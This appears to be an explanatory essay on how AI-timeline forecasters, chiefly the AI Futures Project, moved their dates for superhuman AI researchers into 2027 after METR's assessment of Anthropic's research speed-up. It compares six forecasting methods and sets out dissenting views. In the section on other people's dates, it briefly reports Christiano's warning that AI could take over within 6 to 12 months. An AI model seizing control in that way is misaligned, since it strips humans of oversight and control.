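On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts much earlier. Lifland and colleagues now all think SAR, the point at which a company would choose automated researchers over the world's best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027. They give TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

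METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. The new forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. The group published them in a hurry and warned that the modelling may contain errors, though it doubts that any would overturn the main conclusions.

### From a doubled pace to a 1.7-fold speed-up

METR's central guesses were that the pace doubled and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of separate causes multiply, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15. AI's factor matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. The earlier calculation, which took 80% of the added speed, gives nearly the same answer.

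METR's uncertainty matters much more. The table covers the range of paces that wouldn't surprise METR, with two possible shares for AI.

| Pace compared with before | AI's contribution if it explains 80% | If it explains 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 1.7 |

### Six routes to a date

The group turned the new evidence into dates for SAR in six ways.

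| Method | What the forecasters extend | Does AI's help speed up later progress? | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, in a straight line | No | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own reports, exponentially | No | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's R&D tasks that AI does | No | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra point | Only in that each point adds more than the last | July or December 2027 |
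| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software alone | Yes | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated runs that match the 1.7 | Yes | February 2027 |

The taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It gives July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the parameters. A rough version assumes that AI's taste matched the median researcher's in September 2026 and that effective compute keeps growing almost 90-fold a year (6.4 doublings), the rate that Anthropic's AECI scores seem to imply. With the taste settings from August, SAR arrives as follows.

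| Settings | Doublings of effective compute from median to best researcher | SAR at the recent pace | SAR at the pace before October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 5.3 | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| Halstead | 5.9 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| Lifland | 6.9 | October 2027 | October 2028 |

Even without any acceleration at Anthropic, this calculation gives a date of 2028 for SAR, so the early date depends heavily on AI's starting level of taste, which nobody has measured for research as a whole. At the recent pace, the date is three or four months later for each standard deviation that AI's taste was below the median researcher's in September. Jaffe and Sherburn's results would justify a higher starting point for small experiments, but the right starting point could be far lower for choosing between research proposals, where most models scored near chance.

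The uplift method relies on the uplift that Anthropic's staff report for themselves. Their answers rose from fourfold in the spring survey to as much as 12-fold in the October polls. If they kept tripling every six to eight months, they would reach between 200-fold and 500-fold by mid-2028, when this method predicts SAR. If staff had always reported twice the true uplift, the predicted date would slip by only four or five months. But the growth rate is also uncertain, because the survey and the polls used different methods. Lifland and colleagues think that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious, because it ignores AI's effect on later progress, but that the self-reports may be too high.

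The third method uses a graph from Anthropic that tracks how much of its R&D work AI does at each level of autonomy. AI completed 1% of the work with only high-level supervision in March and 26% in August. A straight line through those figures reaches 100% in November 2027, which matches the group's "late 2027". An S-shaped curve through them reaches 99% as early as April 2027. Both extrapolations assume that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the trend implies, and that researchers don't discover new tasks only people can do. The figures also cover work done under high-level supervision, whereas SAR requires automated researchers to work without supervision.

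In the ECI method, the forecasters infer that each point of capability has recently added more research speed than earlier points did, and they extend this increase in a straight line. If the staff's reports of past uplift are accurate, the forecast for SAR is December 2027. If AI barely helped a year ago and the whole speed-up has happened since, the effect of each point has been rising more steeply, and the forecast is July.

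A simplified calculation gives a similar result for the July case. It assumes that AI gave no speed-up in November 2025 and has made algorithms improve twice as fast by November 2026. If capability rises steadily and the effect of each additional point grows linearly from zero, the logarithm of the speed-up grows with the square of time. After 20 months, the logarithm is (20/12)², or about 2.8, times as large as after 12, so by July 2027 algorithms improve about 2^2.8, or seven, times as fast. That is close to the research speed at SAR in the simplified run of the AI Futures Model described earlier. But the result depends on how fast a growth rate is itself growing, which is hard to estimate reliably from about a year of noisy data.

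Tom Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in around a year, so SAR would arrive before that, sometime in 2027. The prediction assumes a "software-only singularity", in which better algorithms alone keep progress accelerating. Someone who gives that assumption a 40% chance can put at most 40% weight on the model's date. Under most uplift assumptions consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

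For the last method, the forecasters kept the AI Futures Model and its parameter ranges unchanged and discarded every simulated run in which AI wasn't speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median remaining run, SAR arrives in February 2027. The date moves later when they also require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because this removes many runs that were below 1.2 in May and grew faster to reach 1.7 in November.

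February is very early even under the model's own assumptions. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste matched a median researcher's in September, which leaves five months to match the best researchers. To close that gap by then at the August settings, effective compute would have to grow two to two and a half times as fast as Anthropic's scores now suggest. The surviving runs must have either that growth or taste that improves unusually quickly.

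Most of the six dates fall in the second half of 2027, but this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be, because the first and last methods use the same model and nearly all the recent data come from Anthropic. If Anthropic's benchmark scores or its staff's impressions overstate progress, several of the dates are too early.

### An observation with odds of under 4%

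In August, the group's fastest model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Either something unlikely has happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high.

How much to trust METR's figure over Kokotajlo's August forecast depends on how reliable METR is. Suppose METR would report a figure this high half the time if the speed-up were real, and one time in ten if it weren't. Kokotajlo's forecast gave the speed-up about a 4% chance, so it would be real in about 40 of 1,000 cases. METR would report a figure this high in 20 of those cases and in 96 of the other 960. Given the report, the chance that the speed-up is real is therefore 20 in 116, or about 17%. If METR would report such a figure only one time in 50 when the speed-up wasn't real, the chance would be about 51%.

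So a forecaster who fully trusted the August model would have had good reason to doubt METR. Lifland and colleagues trusted METR more than their model, which is defensible because METR spent weeks with Anthropic's internal data, while the model's parameters were mostly guesses. As a result, the model had little influence on the most important step of the new forecast.

They looked for explanations in both the parameters and the structure of the model, but they call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading explanations concerns coding in the period just before AC. This seems plausible because making overall progress 1.7 times as fast in the simplified run takes roughly a tenfold speed-up in coding, while Kokotajlo's August estimate of the current coding speed-up was only twofold.

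The model could be wrong about how fast coding has become, how much fast coding helps, or how good AI's taste already is. Filtering the runs changes the model's parameters but not its structure, so it tends to select runs in which AI's taste is already good. If fast coding helps research more than the model allows, AI could have produced the 1.7 speed-up with much weaker taste. SAR would then arrive later than February 2027, because in this model it depends on AI matching the best researchers' taste.

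### How the team's dates have moved

The group's medians have moved in both directions since *AI 2027*, and comparing them is harder than it looks because the milestone keeps changing.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
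| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All of them | SAR | 2027 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog of one of the scenario's writers, explains that Kokotajlo's median first slipped by a year while the team was still working on the scenario. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for fast progress.

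The *AI Futures Model* (2025) then pushed the dates back by several years, but by April the AI Futures Project was moving them closer again. Its reasons included new data from METR and a shorter estimated doubling time for time horizons, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought AC required, at 80% reliability, from three working years to one. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings AC about six months closer.

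According to Lifland and colleagues, the 80% intervals around the August medians for AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland and from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo. The November forecast for SAR is therefore far from what they had expected on average, but their ranges had always included rapid progress in 2027. In August the AI Futures Project also changed the definition of its forecasts. It had been inconsistent about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and it decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically possible. If a milestone arrives later than forecast, the reason could then be policy rather than a mistake about the technology.

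The group also checks its scenario against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August the estimate had risen to 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, but AI's speed-up of research was further behind the scenario than the other measures. In November, the 1.7 figure put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. That three-month jump partly reflects real progress at Anthropic, but it also shows how uncertain estimates of the speed-up were before METR's assessment.

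### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler argument. By Cotra's figures, an Anthropic researcher can now do in about a month what used to take a year. Better models should shorten that further, which would bring still better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

This toy calculation of compounding assumes that progress now runs at twice the old pace, so what used to take a year takes six months. The table shows how long five years' worth of progress at the old pace would take, depending on how much each year's worth raises the pace.

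| Increase in pace after each old-style year of progress | Time for five old-style years of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 30 months |
| 1.4-fold | 17 months |
| 2-fold | 12 months |

The AI Futures Project's inputs suggest the figure of 1.4, because AI's contribution rose from 1.2 to 1.7, a factor of about 1.4, over six months in which Anthropic made about a year of progress at the old pace. The calculation ignores new ideas getting harder to find, scarce chips and the time it takes to train a model. Nobody knows whether superintelligence is five or fifteen years of progress away at the old pace.

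Cotra, who hasn't seen the redacted evidence, calls the extrapolation naive and the tenfold labour uplift behind it very uncertain. It is best read as a lower limit on the time remaining if METR is right and no obstacles slow progress.

### Other people's dates

Most other forecasts concern different milestones, and several are considerably later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks SAR in 2027 is less than 50% likely, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows development, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano's 6 to 12 months is a warning about a possible outcome, not a median forecast for automated research.

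Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In late November Patel also hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has long argued for much later dates. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they differ mainly over the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil says about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, which both agreed isn't a huge difference. Yet Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Two people's medians can be 13 years apart even when they give fairly similar odds for the next two years, if one of their distributions has a long tail.

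Ryan Greenblatt's views are harder to date. Redwood Research's older post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 would probably be wrong. Powerful AI is a broader milestone than SAR, so the post doesn't conflict with SAR arriving later in 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most distant dates. Its panel forecast when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's assessment. A single occupation in which AI lagged would delay the panel's milestone, so full automation of AI research could come decades earlier without contradicting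 these forecasts.

Track records favour shorter dates, but only slightly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so accuracy on next year's benchmarks is apparently little help in judging who is right about the date of full automation.

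### The case against 2027

Tadepalli thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely. Tadepalli disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused, and also objects to the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to an AI that outperforms experts in other fields (TED-AI). People who expect a long wait for superintelligence mostly don't dispute that AI speeds up AI research. They think even a superhuman AI researcher would need data from other fields, some of it slow to collect, before it could outperform experts in those fields. METR's assessment of the speed-up contains no evidence for or against this bottleneck. Tadepalli finds it plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

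This objection greatly affects the dates for TED-AI but hardly changes those for SAR. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance. The forecaster must then think that if SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI has about a 70% chance of following before the year ends. If a shortage of data lowers this to 20%, the overall chance of TED-AI in 2027 falls to 14%.

The forecasters' posts predate Tadepalli's but contain partial answers. Lifland pointed out in August that the AI Futures Model implicitly assumes data improve in proportion to algorithms, and guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen the forecast a bit where synthetic data aren't good enough. Halstead allowed for unknown bottlenecks by making the takeoff from AC to TED-AI last at least six months in a quarter of the simulations. Both adjustments are small, given that Tadepalli regards this issue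 as the main disagreement about superintelligence. Mowshowitz, however, expects SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI because SAR can build better AI.

The November forecast also relies heavily on one document, METR's assessment, whose most informative evidence is mostly secret. In the rough taste calculation above, a smaller acceleration would delay SAR by less than one might expect. If Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.4-fold, the figure METR gets when it includes other developers' models, SAR would arrive between November 2027 and March 2028. The filtered model is far more sensitive to the size of the acceleration, because the 1.7 determines which of its runs are kept.

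Data from other companies suggest slower progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared popular extrapolations of time horizons with the length of research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and those implied by *AI 2027* were more than 110 times either company's figure. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that is right, the delay is still growing. None of the six November methods extrapolates time horizons, so the gap can't be applied directly to their dates. But it is a reason to distrust AECI, which is also based on benchmark scores, as a measure of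 how well AI copes with untidy research.

Tadepalli calls people's updates to their forecasts "suspiciously asymmetric". After METR's assessment, some people posted that it had made them feel physically ill, and many brought their dates forward. Within weeks, OpenAI published a much lower estimate of uplift and Google DeepMind returned to the frontier. Anyone who moves their dates for alarming evidence should be ready to move them back for reassuring evidence. The AI Futures Project can fairly defend itself, because in December 2025 it changed its forecast to dates years later. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks many people were only now correcting an earlier failure to listen, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

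One remedy is to record in advance how much each possible finding would change a forecast. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot study of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated how likely rapid acceleration from automated AI research would be, and how it would affect society, if AI systems achieved various hypothetical evaluation results. Eighteen people are too few to represent a field. But if today's forecasters had written down in October what a doubled pace at Anthropic would mean for SAR, it would now be much easier to tell whether they had overreacted.
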